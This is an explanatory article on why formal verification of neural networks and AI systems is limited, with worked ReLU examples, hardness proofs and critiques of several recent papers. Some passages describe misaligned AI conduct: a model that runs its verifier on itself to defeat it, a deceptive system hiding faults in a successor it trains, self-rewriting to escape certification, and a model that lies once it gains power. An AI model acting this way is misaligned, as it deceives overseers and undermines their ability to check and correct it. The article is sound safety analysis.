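# Limits of formal verification for learned AI systems

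## What verifying a learned system means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise requirement on every input in a stated domain, whereas testing checks the system's outputs on only some inputs. Computer scientists first developed formal verification for hand-designed hardware and software. Over roughly the past decade, they have extended it to learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers set during training rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include language models, image classifiers and many robot controllers.

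Some researchers argue that the verification of learned systems has limits that no amount of engineering will remove. They claim that no finite set of verification or alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as people intend) can deal with every behaviour of every model. They also claim that models that are safe, and stay safe under small disturbances, fill a vanishingly small part of the space of possible models, or a part with no volume at all. Jasper Yao's preprint *The Alignment Trap* (2025) contains the fullest statement of both claims. A network with two neurons is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary they use.

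### Weights, policies and specifications

A neural network turns an input into an output by repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying a simple non-linear function. The multipliers and added constants are its weights, which training adjusts. In a ReLU network, the non-linear function is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is therefore piecewise linear, so its graph against a single input is a chain of straight segments joined at kinks.

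Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

For positive x, the first term equals x and the second is zero. For negative x, the first is zero and the second equals −x. The network therefore computes |x|, the distance of x from zero. This mapping from inputs to outputs is its policy. Different weights can produce the same policy. For example, doubling the weight into the first neuron and halving the weight out of it gives ½·max(0, 2x) + max(0, −x), which is still |x|. Infinitely many points in weight space (the space with one dimension per weight) share this policy, so "safe policies are rare" and "safe weights are rare" are separate claims.

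A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Suppose a robot gripper applies force y for input x, and any force above 1.5 crushes the object. The specification is y ≤ 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. A proof establishes only that condition on that domain. If the gripper receives x = 3, or if the object breaks at 1.2, the gripper can break the object even though the proof is correct.

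Few of the things people want from a language model take this form. People don't agree on which inputs "Do not manipulate the user" covers or which outputs violate it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that human values conflict, vary between groups and shift over time, partly under the influence of AI systems themselves. He grants that a narrow target can be explicit, such as restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. The word "policy" also has more than one meaning. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) asks whether one can certify that a single input-output pair complies with a policy, meaning a written rule, as in company policy, rather than the mapping from inputs to outputs that the word usually refers to in machine learning.

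### What testing can miss

Suppose an engineer tests the gripper network at 21 evenly spaced points: −1, −0.9, and so on up to 1. Every output is at most 1, so every test passes. Now add three neurons:

y = |x| + 100·[max(0, x − 0.54) − 2·max(0, x − 0.55) + max(0, x − 0.56)].

The bracket is zero everywhere except between 0.54 and 0.56, where it rises to 0.01 and falls back. Multiplying it by 100 adds a spike of height 1 to the graph, so at x = 0.55 the output is 1.55 and the object breaks. All 21 tests still pass because the nearest test points, 0.5 and 0.6, lie outside the spike.

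The output exceeds 1.5 only for x between about 0.5495 and 0.5505, a stretch of length 0.001 in a domain of length 2. If inputs arrive uniformly at random, the failure rate ε, the share of inputs on which the policy acts unsafely, is 0.0005, or one in 2,000. A thousand random tests would miss the fault with probability 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, about 61%, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 6,000 tests. Random testing can thus show that the failure rate is probably below some figure for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, but it cannot establish that the rate is zero. The rate also depends on where the inputs come from, and ε is 1 if an attacker who knows about the spike always sends 0.55.

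*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) extends this point to AI agents, which act in rounds based on a stored context. A verifier that can only run the agent must test every possible context before concluding that it is safe, because a safe agent and an unsafe one can behave identically on every context tried so far. This result does not apply to a verifier that can also read the agent's weights.

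### A proof by hand

Interval bound propagation pushes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. If x is anywhere from −1 to 1, the first neuron, max(0, x), lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. These three lines of arithmetic bound the output for infinitely many inputs.

It also fails to prove the specification, because the upper bound of 2 is above the limit of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The bound is too high because it is computed as if the two neurons were independent, which allows both to equal 1 at once. No single x can cause that. Splitting the domain at zero and bounding each half separately fixes the problem.

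| Inputs considered | max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | Bound on y | Proves y ≤ 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | No |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Yes |

The last two rows together cover every input from −1 to 1, so they prove that the network is safe on all of them, including those nobody will ever test.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system. Interval bounds are sound because the true output always lies inside the computed interval, so they never certify the five-neuron network with the spike, however finely the domain is cut. A verifier is complete if it never rejects a safe system. The single pass over the whole domain is incomplete, as the first row of the table shows. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is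 complete.

For a ReLU network of fixed size and a specification like this one, a verifier can have both properties. Each neuron is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). Fix that choice for every neuron and the network becomes linear, so that linear programming finds its exact maximum over the inputs that match the choice. Going through all the combinations settles the question. The trouble is their number, which can reach 2ⁿ for n neurons, and practical tools save time by accepting looser bounds. Looseness grows quickly. On the five-neuron network a single pass gives an upper bound of 92, where the true maximum is 1.55. A rejection from such a tool may mean that the network is unsafe or only that the bound is poor, and it takes an actual bad input, such as x = 0.55, to tell the two apart. (All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Real computers round, and a careful proof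 has to allow for that too.)

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, also uses the terms "sound" and "complete", but for programs in general. His verifier is a "rulebook", a list of permitted programs in which every entry comes with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The list is sound if every program on it is safe, and complete if it includes every safe program. He proves that no rulebook can be both sound and complete for programs with no limit on their running time, even when the safety rule is as simple as "never perform this forbidden operation". The ReLU case is different because a network of fixed size stops after a fixed amount of work, while an arbitrary program may run forever.

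His result is about universal coverage, a guarantee that holds for every system in a class and every input. The table above verifies only one network, so a proof that universal coverage is impossible would not invalidate it.

### Existence, training and confirmation

Arguments about the limits of verification often conflate three questions: whether safe models exist, whether training produces one, and whether anyone can confirm that a given model is safe.

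It is easy to show that a model satisfying the specification exists. If every weight of the gripper network is zero, its output is always zero, which satisfies the specification, but the gripper never picks anything up. The question worth debating is whether models can be both safe and useful, and the answer depends on how useful they must be.

Whether training finds a safe model depends on the data, the training method and the starting point. Training is a directed search, so it could find safe models even if they are rare. Whether a model can be confirmed safe depends on the checker and what it may inspect. In Pérez-Acle's setting, there are infinitely many safe programs, but no checker confirms all of them and no unsafe ones. By contrast, anyone can analyse the five-neuron network completely, but it is unsafe. Training could also conceivably produce safe models regularly without anyone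 being able to prove that any of them is safe.

Großmann distinguishes constructing a safe system from certifying one, although he thinks both are infeasible in general once deployment is open-ended. Yao separates the two less strictly. He presents his theorem about the volume of the safe set as a barrier to finding a safe model, but that is a claim about training, and it needs a further premise about how training searches for models.

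### Measure, and what "measure zero" leaves open

A measure is a rule that assigns sizes to sets. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. Suppose a straight horizontal line crosses a square with sides of length 1. The line fits inside a strip of area 0.01, a thinner strip of area 0.0001, and so on without end, so it has measure zero even though it contains infinitely many points. A disc of radius 0.1 inside the square has an area of about 0.03. A dart thrown at random at the square hits the disc about 3% of the time and hits the line with probability zero.

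A set with very small measure is different from a set with measure zero, but the two are easy to confuse in high dimensions. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 fills about 2.6 ten-billionths of a cube with sides of length 1. Points chosen at random from the cube would practically never land in the ball. Yet the ball has positive measure, and it contains every point within 0.1 of its centre.

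That room to move is the idea behind open sets. A set is open if every point in it has a small ball around it that lies wholly inside the set. The disc without its rim is open, but the line is not, because any step up or down leaves it. Every nonempty open set has positive measure. The converse is false. A set can have full measure and contain no ball, as the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 do. There is a fraction between any two of them, so they contain no interval, but their total length is 1.

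The gripper network shows how this applies to weights. It has four, two going into the neurons (1 and −1) and two coming out (1 and 1). If each weight drifts by up to 0.2 in either direction, only one neuron is on for any x in the domain, and the output is at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, which is still under the limit. The safe weights therefore include a four-dimensional box with sides of 0.4 and a volume of 0.0256, so they have positive measure for this network and specification. Showing the same for large networks or stricter notions of safety would take more argument.

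Training can reach a set of measure zero. Suppose that a model has a single weight w and that only w = 1 is acceptable, so the acceptable set is one point on an infinite line. The model is trained by gradient descent (repeated steps downhill on an error score) with the score (w − 1)². The slope at w is 2(w − 1), so subtracting half the slope from w gives exactly 1 from any starting point.

Finally, the size of the set of safe models depends on the measure chosen. Imagine a device with one weight between 0 and 1 that stops when the weight is below 0.9 and goes otherwise, and suppose that only stopping is safe. Half of the possible policies are safe, but safe weights make up 90% of the weight space by length. If training always ends at 0.95, none of the trained devices is safe. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. An unbounded weight space has infinite volume, so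 the share of safe models in it has no meaning until someone picks a bounded region or a probability distribution.

### The two claims and their source

Impossibility results about AI are older than Yao's paper. Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that advanced AI may be uncontrollable, collected many of them in a 2023 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*. Versions of the coverage claim also appear outside computer science. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* bases its argument on the point that the same safety-test data fit infinitely many aligned and misaligned goals.

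Yao's coverage claim is that for any countable list of alignment techniques, finite or infinite, there is a policy that no technique on the list aligns. His rarity claim is that in the parameter space of a ReLU network, the set of weights that produce robustly ε-safe policies has Lebesgue measure zero. In the proof of the rarity claim, ε is the distance between the inputs and the network's decision boundary, but elsewhere in the paper it is an error rate.

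*The Alignment Trap* is a preprint by a single author. Yao credits large language models with helping him develop the proofs. He also announced that a formal verification of the core theorems was in progress in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. In this kind of verification, according to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a person checks the short, readable statement and the system checks the long mechanical argument behind it. One of Yao's theorems, on why training misses the safe set, takes it as an axiom that this set is thin. Lean would confirm that the theorem follows from the axiom, but a person would still have to judge whether the axiom is true.

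No finished Lean proof appears to have come out by autumn 2026. A second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), neither cites the first paper nor mentions Lean, and it measures the share of input space, not weight space, on which a network is stable. Its central formula makes that share shrink exponentially as the network grows. In the worked example, with two-dimensional inputs and disturbances of 0.001, the largest safe network has a complexity of 0.000028, less than one neuron. This result is stronger evidence against the formula than against networks. The derivation treats every border between linear pieces as the site of a catastrophe, but a ReLU network is continuous, and only its slope changes at a border. The gripper network, for example, has such a border at x = 0, where it applies no force.

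That preprint's more general argument relies on a theorem of Hassler Whitney for the premise that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities. But for maps from the plane to the plane, Whitney's typical singularities lie along curves, with isolated exceptional points, and a curve in the plane has measure zero. Yao also assigns "measure 1" to a set of smooth functions without naming the measure, and spaces of smooth functions have no counterpart of Lebesgue measure that could serve as the default.

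Later authors have mostly cited the first paper without examining its proofs. *The Specification Trap* (2025) reports the measure-zero theorem as proved, along with the theorem that checking safety is coNP-complete (among the hardest problems in a class with no known fast general method). It disagrees about the cause, which it takes to be specifications that stay fixed. Großmann cites Yao only for the coNP result and adds that such worst-case theorems do not make every restricted system hard to verify. No published critique seems to have checked the measure-zero proof line by line.

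## Proofs that checking safety is undecidable or intractable

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. It is intractable if some algorithm answers it, but the running time grows so fast with the size of the case that solving large cases is impractical. Researchers have proved undecidability results about the question "Is this system safe?" for programs with unlimited memory, and intractability results for finite networks like those that companies deploy.

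### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not. "Never outputs the command to release the brakes" meets both conditions. "Has fewer than 1,000 lines of code" is not semantic, and a computer can check it by counting the lines.

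The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program P, started on a given input i, ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm answers this for all programs and inputs. Now suppose that someone had a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs the forbidden command. Take any P and i, and write a new program Q that ignores its own input and carries out two steps:

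1. Run P on i, discarding anything it outputs.
2. If that run stops, output the forbidden command.

Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program is safe. For any program P and input i, we can write a program Q that is unsafe if P stops on i and safe if P runs forever. The checker could examine Q without running it, and its verdict would show whether P stops on i. No algorithm can determine that for every P and i, so the checker cannot exist.

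Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to alignment. They assume that someone has already written a judge function, a program that returns True if an output is acceptable for a given input, and ask whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies the judge on every input. Their reduction treats a program that never answers as misaligned. Under a rule such as "never output the forbidden command", such a program counts as safe, so the proof needs the reversed construction used for Q, but the conclusion is the same.

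They also describe an adversary that defeats the verifier directly. An AI model with a copy of the verifier and of its own code runs the verifier on itself. It then makes the verdict wrong by producing an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned" and only acceptable outputs if the verdict is "misaligned".

Real computers have finite memory. A computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, so a program that runs on it without new input must either stop within 2ᴹ steps or return to an earlier state and loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such a machine, but waiting 2ᴹ steps is infeasible for any realistic M. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that deployed language models fall outside Rice's theorem because they have finite numerical precision and a fixed context window (the maximum length of text a model can take in at once). The theorem does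 apply to some idealised versions of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, because researchers have proved that these can simulate any program. An agent that can run code and write files is closer to these idealised versions, but its storage is still finite.

In response to the objection that real computers have finite memory, Melo and colleagues argue that checking a finite computer would take a much larger one, checking that one would take a larger one still, and so on without end. This argument has three weaknesses. First, their adversary has to run the verifier, so it needs at least as much computing power as the verifier. If the verifier may use more time and memory than any system it judges, none of those systems can run it as the adversary must. Second, the verifier doesn't need a bigger verifier to check it, since people can prove a short checking program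 correct by hand. Third, checking takes a much larger computer if the method goes through all the machine's states, but a proof can often avoid doing that.

### Programs built from proven parts

Rice's theorem rules out a checker for arbitrary programs, but Melo and colleagues propose a way to build systems that have a desired property by construction. They start from a finite set of components that provably have the property and combine them only through operations that provably preserve it, which yields an infinite list of such systems. A developer needs only one safe program that does the job, so the list doesn't have to contain every safe program. No such list can contain them all if safety means never outputting the forbidden command. Running every program on every input, for longer and longer, eventually exposes each unsafe one, so a complete list of the safe ones would give a way to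 decide safety for any program, which Rice's theorem rules out.

Melo and colleagues use halting as their main example, and they want every alignment requirement to include it. A single layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. Other properties are harder to preserve when networks are combined. If two gripper networks each apply a force of at most 1.5 and a designer adds their outputs, the total can reach 3. The designer has to prove that each combining operation preserves the property, as well as proving that each part has it.

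For a network that always halts and takes L bits of input, one could in principle put all 2ᴸ inputs to the judge. Melo and colleagues suggest something cheaper: run the judge on every output during use, and replace each rejected output with a harmless default. The gripper illustrates how little proof this can take. The five-neuron network with the hidden spike breaks the object at x = 0.55, where its output y is 1.55. Add one more neuron, so that the output becomes

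z = 1.5 − max(0, 1.5 − y).

The subtracted term is never negative, so z is at most 1.5 for any y. When y is at most 1.5, z equals y. This one line of algebra proves the capped network safe, and it would also work if y came from a network with a trillion weights.

The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. Großmann cites a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. He also cites Ball and colleagues, who in 2026 constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Filtering therefore guarantees only the property the judge computes, which may be a poor substitute for the one people want.

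Rice's argument also extends to systems that rewrite themselves. A system that refuses every request today is easy to certify, but tonight it could replace itself with a program Q that is safe only if another program P never stops on input i. So no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next update.

A certificate can remain valid even when a system's behaviour changes. Suppose the gripper's controller retrains itself every night but cannot alter the final neuron that caps the force. Its behaviour below the limit keeps changing, but the force never exceeds 1.5. The theorem rules out a general test for arbitrary updates, but a designer can still restrict the system to updates that leave a proof intact.

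### A logic formula inside a network

A network of fixed size always finishes computing, so the obstacle to checking specifications like the gripper's is time. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can verify in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The question of whether a ReLU network violates its specification on any input is in NP when the specification consists of linear inequalities. The certificate is an on-or-off setting for each neuron, because once those settings are fixed, linear programming can find an input that violates the specification.

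The opposite question, "Does it meet its specification everywhere?", is in coNP, the class in which every "no" has a short certificate but a "yes" may not. The hardest questions in NP and in coNP are called complete for their class, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for the whole class. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproven.

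In the 2017 paper that introduced the verification tool Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Agarwal uses "NP-complete" for the problem of deciding whether every input satisfies the specification. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violation exists, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete. The difference has little practical effect, because a fast algorithm for either problem would also solve the other.

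Yao reaches coNP-completeness through TAUTOLOGY, the question of whether a logical formula is true however one sets its variables. TAUTOLOGY is coNP-complete. Given a formula with m variables, he builds a policy that takes m bits as input and acts safely if they make the formula true, and unsafely if they make it false. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is a tautology. Take these two formulas with three variables:

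φ = (a and b) or (not a) or c

ψ = (a and b) or (not a) or c or (not b)

| Inputs (1 = true, 0 = false) | Number of inputs | Policy built from φ | Policy built from ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 4 | Safe | Safe |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | Safe | Safe |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | 1 | Safe | Safe |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 | 1 | Unsafe | Safe |

The policy built from φ fails on one of its eight inputs, and the policy built from ψ never fails. With three variables, a person can check every input by hand, but 300 variables give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs. A verifier that always gave the right answer quickly would also solve TAUTOLOGY quickly.

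One step of the proof needs repair. Yao assumes that the system can produce any pattern of yes and no answers on any m inputs, a property he calls EXP(m), but then applies it to all 2ᵐ inputs of m bits. For m = 30, the assumption covers 30 inputs, while the proof needs about a billion. The step can be repaired because the reduction requires only a network that computes the given formula, and a small ReLU network can do that.

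To see how, write down when φ is false: a is true, c is false, and at least one of a and b is false. Replace "not a" with 1 − a, "and" with the smaller of two numbers, and "or" with the larger. This gives a danger score:

D = min(a, 1 − c, max(1 − a, 1 − b)).

A ReLU network can compute maximums and minimums, since max(u, v) = u + max(0, v − u) and min(u, v) = u − max(0, u − v). At a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, the score is 1. The score for ψ adds b as a term inside the minimum. This score never exceeds ½, even when the inputs are fractions between 0 and 1, because a and b would both have to exceed ½, and then 1 − a and 1 − b would both be below ½.

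This works for any formula that, like φ and ψ, is an "or" of "and" terms, and TAUTOLOGY is coNP-complete even for such formulas. If the score exceeds ½ anywhere, rounding each input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that makes the formula false. The specification "D ≤ ½ for all inputs between 0 and 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula is a tautology. The network is about as large as the formula, so proving a simple upper bound on a ReLU network's output is as hard as TAUTOLOGY.

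### A tolerance of one in a billion

Yao extends the result to systems that are allowed to fail occasionally. If a formula with m variables is not a tautology, it is false for at least one of the 2ᵐ assignments, so the policy's failure rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ. For any tolerance ε below 2⁻ᵐ, checking that the failure rate is at most ε is therefore equivalent to checking that it is zero, so it is just as hard.

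Yao then applies this to a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, which he thinks society will demand of high-impact systems. Even at that rate, he points out, an AI making 1,000 decisions per second would fail about every 11.6 days. He claims that this tolerance is in the intractable region "for any sufficiently complex system", but his own threshold implies the opposite, because 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as m grows.

| Input bits, m | Number of inputs, 2ᵐ | Threshold, 2⁻ᵐ | Unsafe inputs allowed by a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ | Does the proof cover 10⁻⁹? |
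|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | Yes |
| 29 | 537 million | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | Yes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | No |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | No |

For a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, the proof applies only to inputs of up to m = 29 bits. At a million evaluations per second, a computer can check all 537 million 29-bit inputs in about nine minutes. Inputs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, are far too numerous to check exhaustively, but the proof does not apply to this tolerance at that length. Yao's argument that the question is in coNP also fails there, because one unsafe input no longer proves that the failure rate exceeds the tolerance.

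A version of the claim holds for any fixed tolerance below one half. The proof gives the policy one extra input bit. When the bit is 0, the policy is unsafe on K fixed inputs, where K is the largest number of failures the tolerance allows. When the bit is 1, the policy follows the formula as before. The total number of unsafe inputs is then K plus the number of assignments that make the formula false, so the policy is within the tolerance exactly when the formula is a tautology. Deciding whether a failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹, for example, is therefore coNP-hard.

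This hardness arises because the verifier may have to distinguish K failing inputs from K + 1, where K is about 2.5 × 10²¹ for 100 variables and the extra bit. Engineers don't need that precision. If the verifier only has to distinguish rates below 10⁻⁹ from rates above 2 × 10⁻⁹, and may occasionally be wrong, tens of billions of random samples are enough for any m. The original result, that proving the complete absence of failures is hard, is the one that matters for long inputs.

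Yao states another threshold in an appendix, using pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. He claims that if such a function controls the catastrophic behaviour, verification requires breaking the cryptography once m reaches ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 2, and is easy below that. If m is the number of input bits and d is the number of parameters, a model with a million parameters reaches the threshold at m = 22. But a computer can try all of the roughly 4.2 million 22-bit inputs without breaking any cryptography.

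### Transformers and texts of any length

Language models take texts of varying length, which makes the question harder. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a transformer that reads a text once and either accepts or rejects it. Transformers use attention, in which each position in the text draws information from other positions. Real models blend information from many positions, but in their simplified model each position copies from only the one with the highest score.

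One proof concerns the problem of deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one text, of any length. This is a safety question if "accept" stands for a forbidden action. The proof shows that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case an algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Under standard assumptions, the running time grows doubly exponentially, as 2 to the power of an exponential.

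Verification can be intractable because a small transformer can enforce rules on enormous texts. In one example, a transformer accepts only texts made of sixteen blocks, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, that each hold a letter, with neighbouring letters obeying a given rule. It uses attention to check that the numbers run in order. With N binary digits there are 2ᴺ blocks, enough to represent the memory of a simulated computer, and a longer text can record a whole computation on that memory step by step. The length of the shortest text the transformer accepts can therefore grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which for N = 10 is a number with 309 digits.

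The question is still decidable, unlike those covered by Rice's theorem. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that an algorithm can translate any transformer of this kind into a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states, and then check the automaton. The automaton may be doubly exponentially large. Fixed numerical precision doesn't remove the hardness, but a context window reduces it. If the model accepts at most T tokens (the units of text that it processes), the shortest bad text has at most T tokens, and a single run of the model confirms that it is bad. That puts the search for a bad text back in NP, measured against the size of the model and T together, though it is still hard in general.

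Bergsträßer and colleagues prove the same hardness result for deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts, which a company might want to check after compressing a model. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), researchers have done little work on verifying transformers.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

Agarwal combines these hardness results with an argument about testing to obtain a trilemma: no verifier for a sufficiently rich class of systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Tractable means that the verifier's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Any two of the three are possible. Reluplex is sound and complete but not tractable, tools that compute loose bounds are sound and tractable but not complete, and a program that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable but not sound.

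Agarwal's argument includes a "semantic barrier", which consists of Rice's theorem and the hardness result for ReLU networks. As worded, it implies that every non-trivial property of feedforward networks is hard to check, which is too broad. For example, "the output at x = 0 is at most 1" is a non-trivial property, but running the network once is enough to check it. The hardness result requires a specification that covers a large range of inputs, like the bound on D.

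The other part, the statistical barrier, arises because a fast verifier can test only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal illustrates it with a classifier that has one weight, θ, between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if its input x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs from 0 to 1, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets identical outputs from both, so it must either certify both, which makes it unsound, or reject both, which makes it incomplete.

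But the verifier could read θ and compare it with 0.05, which would give a sound, complete and immediate verdict on every classifier in the example. Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that takes the system as its input, and measures its running time against the size of the weights, so the definition doesn't forbid reading them. Partway through, however, the proof starts treating the verifier as if it could only query the system. A program that reads the weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as interval bounds do for the gripper.

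A verifier given the specification but not θ needs only one query here, at x = 0.05. The output is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so the verifier certifies no misaligned classifier and every aligned one except the one with θ equal to 0.05. Agarwal also derives that, after n queries, a verifier wrongly rejects aligned classifiers whose values of θ fill an interval of length at least 1/(2(n + 1)). But that derivation sets the limit for alignment after the verifier has chosen its queries, whereas a real verifier would have the limit before choosing them.

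The argument about queries is correct for richer classes, as the gripper's hidden spike shows. This matters for an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a company's model, but the company has the weights and so isn't limited to queries.

If P = NP, a fast algorithm that reads a ReLU network's weights could decide exactly whether the network meets a linear specification. For verifiers with that access, this contradicts Agarwal's further claim that the two barriers are independent, so that the statistical one would remain even if P = NP. The trilemma still holds, because the hardness result is enough to prove it. If P ≠ NP, no verifier is sound, complete and tractable for all ReLU networks and linear specifications, even with full access to the weights.

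### One network and the whole class

A hardness result for a class of networks means that no algorithm is both fast and correct on every network in the class. It doesn't measure how hard any single network is to check. For any one network, either a program that always prints "safe" or a program that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer immediately, but we may not know which. The useful questions about a single network are therefore how long the shortest proof of the right answer is and whether anyone can find it.

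A short proof can cover an enormous number of inputs. The formula "(a and b) or (not a) or (not b)" is always true, because either a and b are both true or at least one of them is false. If a thousand new variables are added to the formula, each joined by another "or", the number of possible assignments passes 10³⁰¹, but the same short argument still proves that the formula is always true. However, if NP and coNP are different classes, as most computer scientists expect, no proof method gives short proofs for every safe ReLU network. Experiments are needed to find out whether the networks that training produces are among those that lack short proofs.

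Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases can mislead, citing Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is slow in its worst case but fast in practice. He argues that advanced AI is different because a capable system will seek out edge cases, a single failure could be catastrophic, and a system might behave well in testing and badly afterwards. These are good reasons to care about every input to a deployed system, but the coNP result concerns the worst case over systems. Finding a network's most dangerous input doesn't make the network hard to verify, and no input makes the capped gripper exceed its limit.

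The worst case over systems matters when whoever chooses the system has a reason to hide a fault. A developer can pick an architecture that makes proofs easy, but a buyer who receives finished weights from an untrusted supplier has a harder task, because the supplier can look for a network that defeats the buyer's verifier. A deceptive AI system that helped train its successor would be in the supplier's position.

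## Proofs that no set of tests or techniques covers every system

However many tests or alignment techniques developers collect, some system will escape all of them, according to a different group of arguments. These arguments concern coverage, whereas the hardness results concern how long a verifier needs. The claim is easy to prove for tests. Yao's proof for techniques fails, although a narrower claim holds.

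### A policy that passes any given tests

The hidden spike in the gripper network works against any finite set of tests, not only the 21 evenly spaced ones. Suppose an engineer commits to n test inputs between −1 and 1. Pick two neighbouring tests a and b (or a test and an end of the domain), call their midpoint m, choose a steepness s, and build

y = |x| + s·[max(0, x − a) − 2·max(0, x − m) + max(0, x − b)].

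As before, the bracket is zero except between two neighbouring tests, so the network passes all n tests. If s is large enough, the force exceeds 1.5 on almost the whole stretch between a and b. The tests divide the domain into at most n + 1 pieces, so the longest piece covers at least 1/(n + 1) of it. With 1,000 tests, a network of five neurons can therefore pass every test and still break about one object in 1,000. With a spike in every gap, a network of about 3,000 neurons passes all the tests and fails on almost every other input.

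Yao proves the general version. The proof requires only an input outside the test set and a system flexible enough to treat that input differently from the tested ones.

For any test set, some unsafe policy passes it, but that policy fails every set that includes one of its bad inputs. It therefore matters whether the tests or the policy are chosen first. If the five-neuron network is already fixed when the engineer draws 1,000 tests at random, they have about a 63% chance of catching its fault. The network that fails almost everywhere would probably fail the first test.

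A finite set of tests can also prove a policy safe if something else limits how much its output changes between test points. Suppose the engineer knows that the gripper's force never changes by more than 10 units per unit of x. Every x lies within 0.05 of one of the 21 test points, where the force is at most 1, so the force is at most 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5 everywhere. The engineer can calculate such a limit from the weights by multiplying the sizes of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, then adding up the results. The original gripper's limit is 2, so its 21 tests prove it safe. The limit for the five-neuron network in the first example is 402, which is too high for the tests to prove that network safe. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of inputs, and a grid with the same spacing needs about 17 trillion tests for ten inputs.

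### Goals that fit the same evidence

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, applies the idea to goals. His January 2025 Scientific American article compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until gaining power over humanity at a chosen future time (midnight on January 1, 2026, in his example) and to lie after that. Both rules fit every observation made before that time. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with "grue", an invented colour word that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before it.

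Arvan concludes that no research can establish, before it is too late, whether a model will misbehave. But the number of rules that fit the evidence doesn't determine how probable they are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will ever start lying, and assigns half of that 1% to its starting on the first day, a quarter to the second, and so on. Infinitely many deceptive rules fit the evidence, one for each possible starting day, but their total probability is only 1%, and it falls to about 0.001% after ten days without a lie.

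Waiting to see whether a model misbehaves does not rule out a trigger that has never occurred. Arvan points out that no language model has ever held real power over humanity, so no test has covered that situation, and a model could start lying only once it had such power.

Arvan extends his conclusion to research on models' inner workings, because researchers can observe a model in only a few of the situations it might face. But an analysis of the weights isn't limited to observed situations. The interval proof for the gripper covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. The lack of a precise specification prevents a similar proof for "tell the truth". Arvan proposes controlling AI through policing and incentives, as societies do with people. This faces the same problem, since "obey the police" and "obey the police until you can defeat them" also fit the same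 past behaviour.
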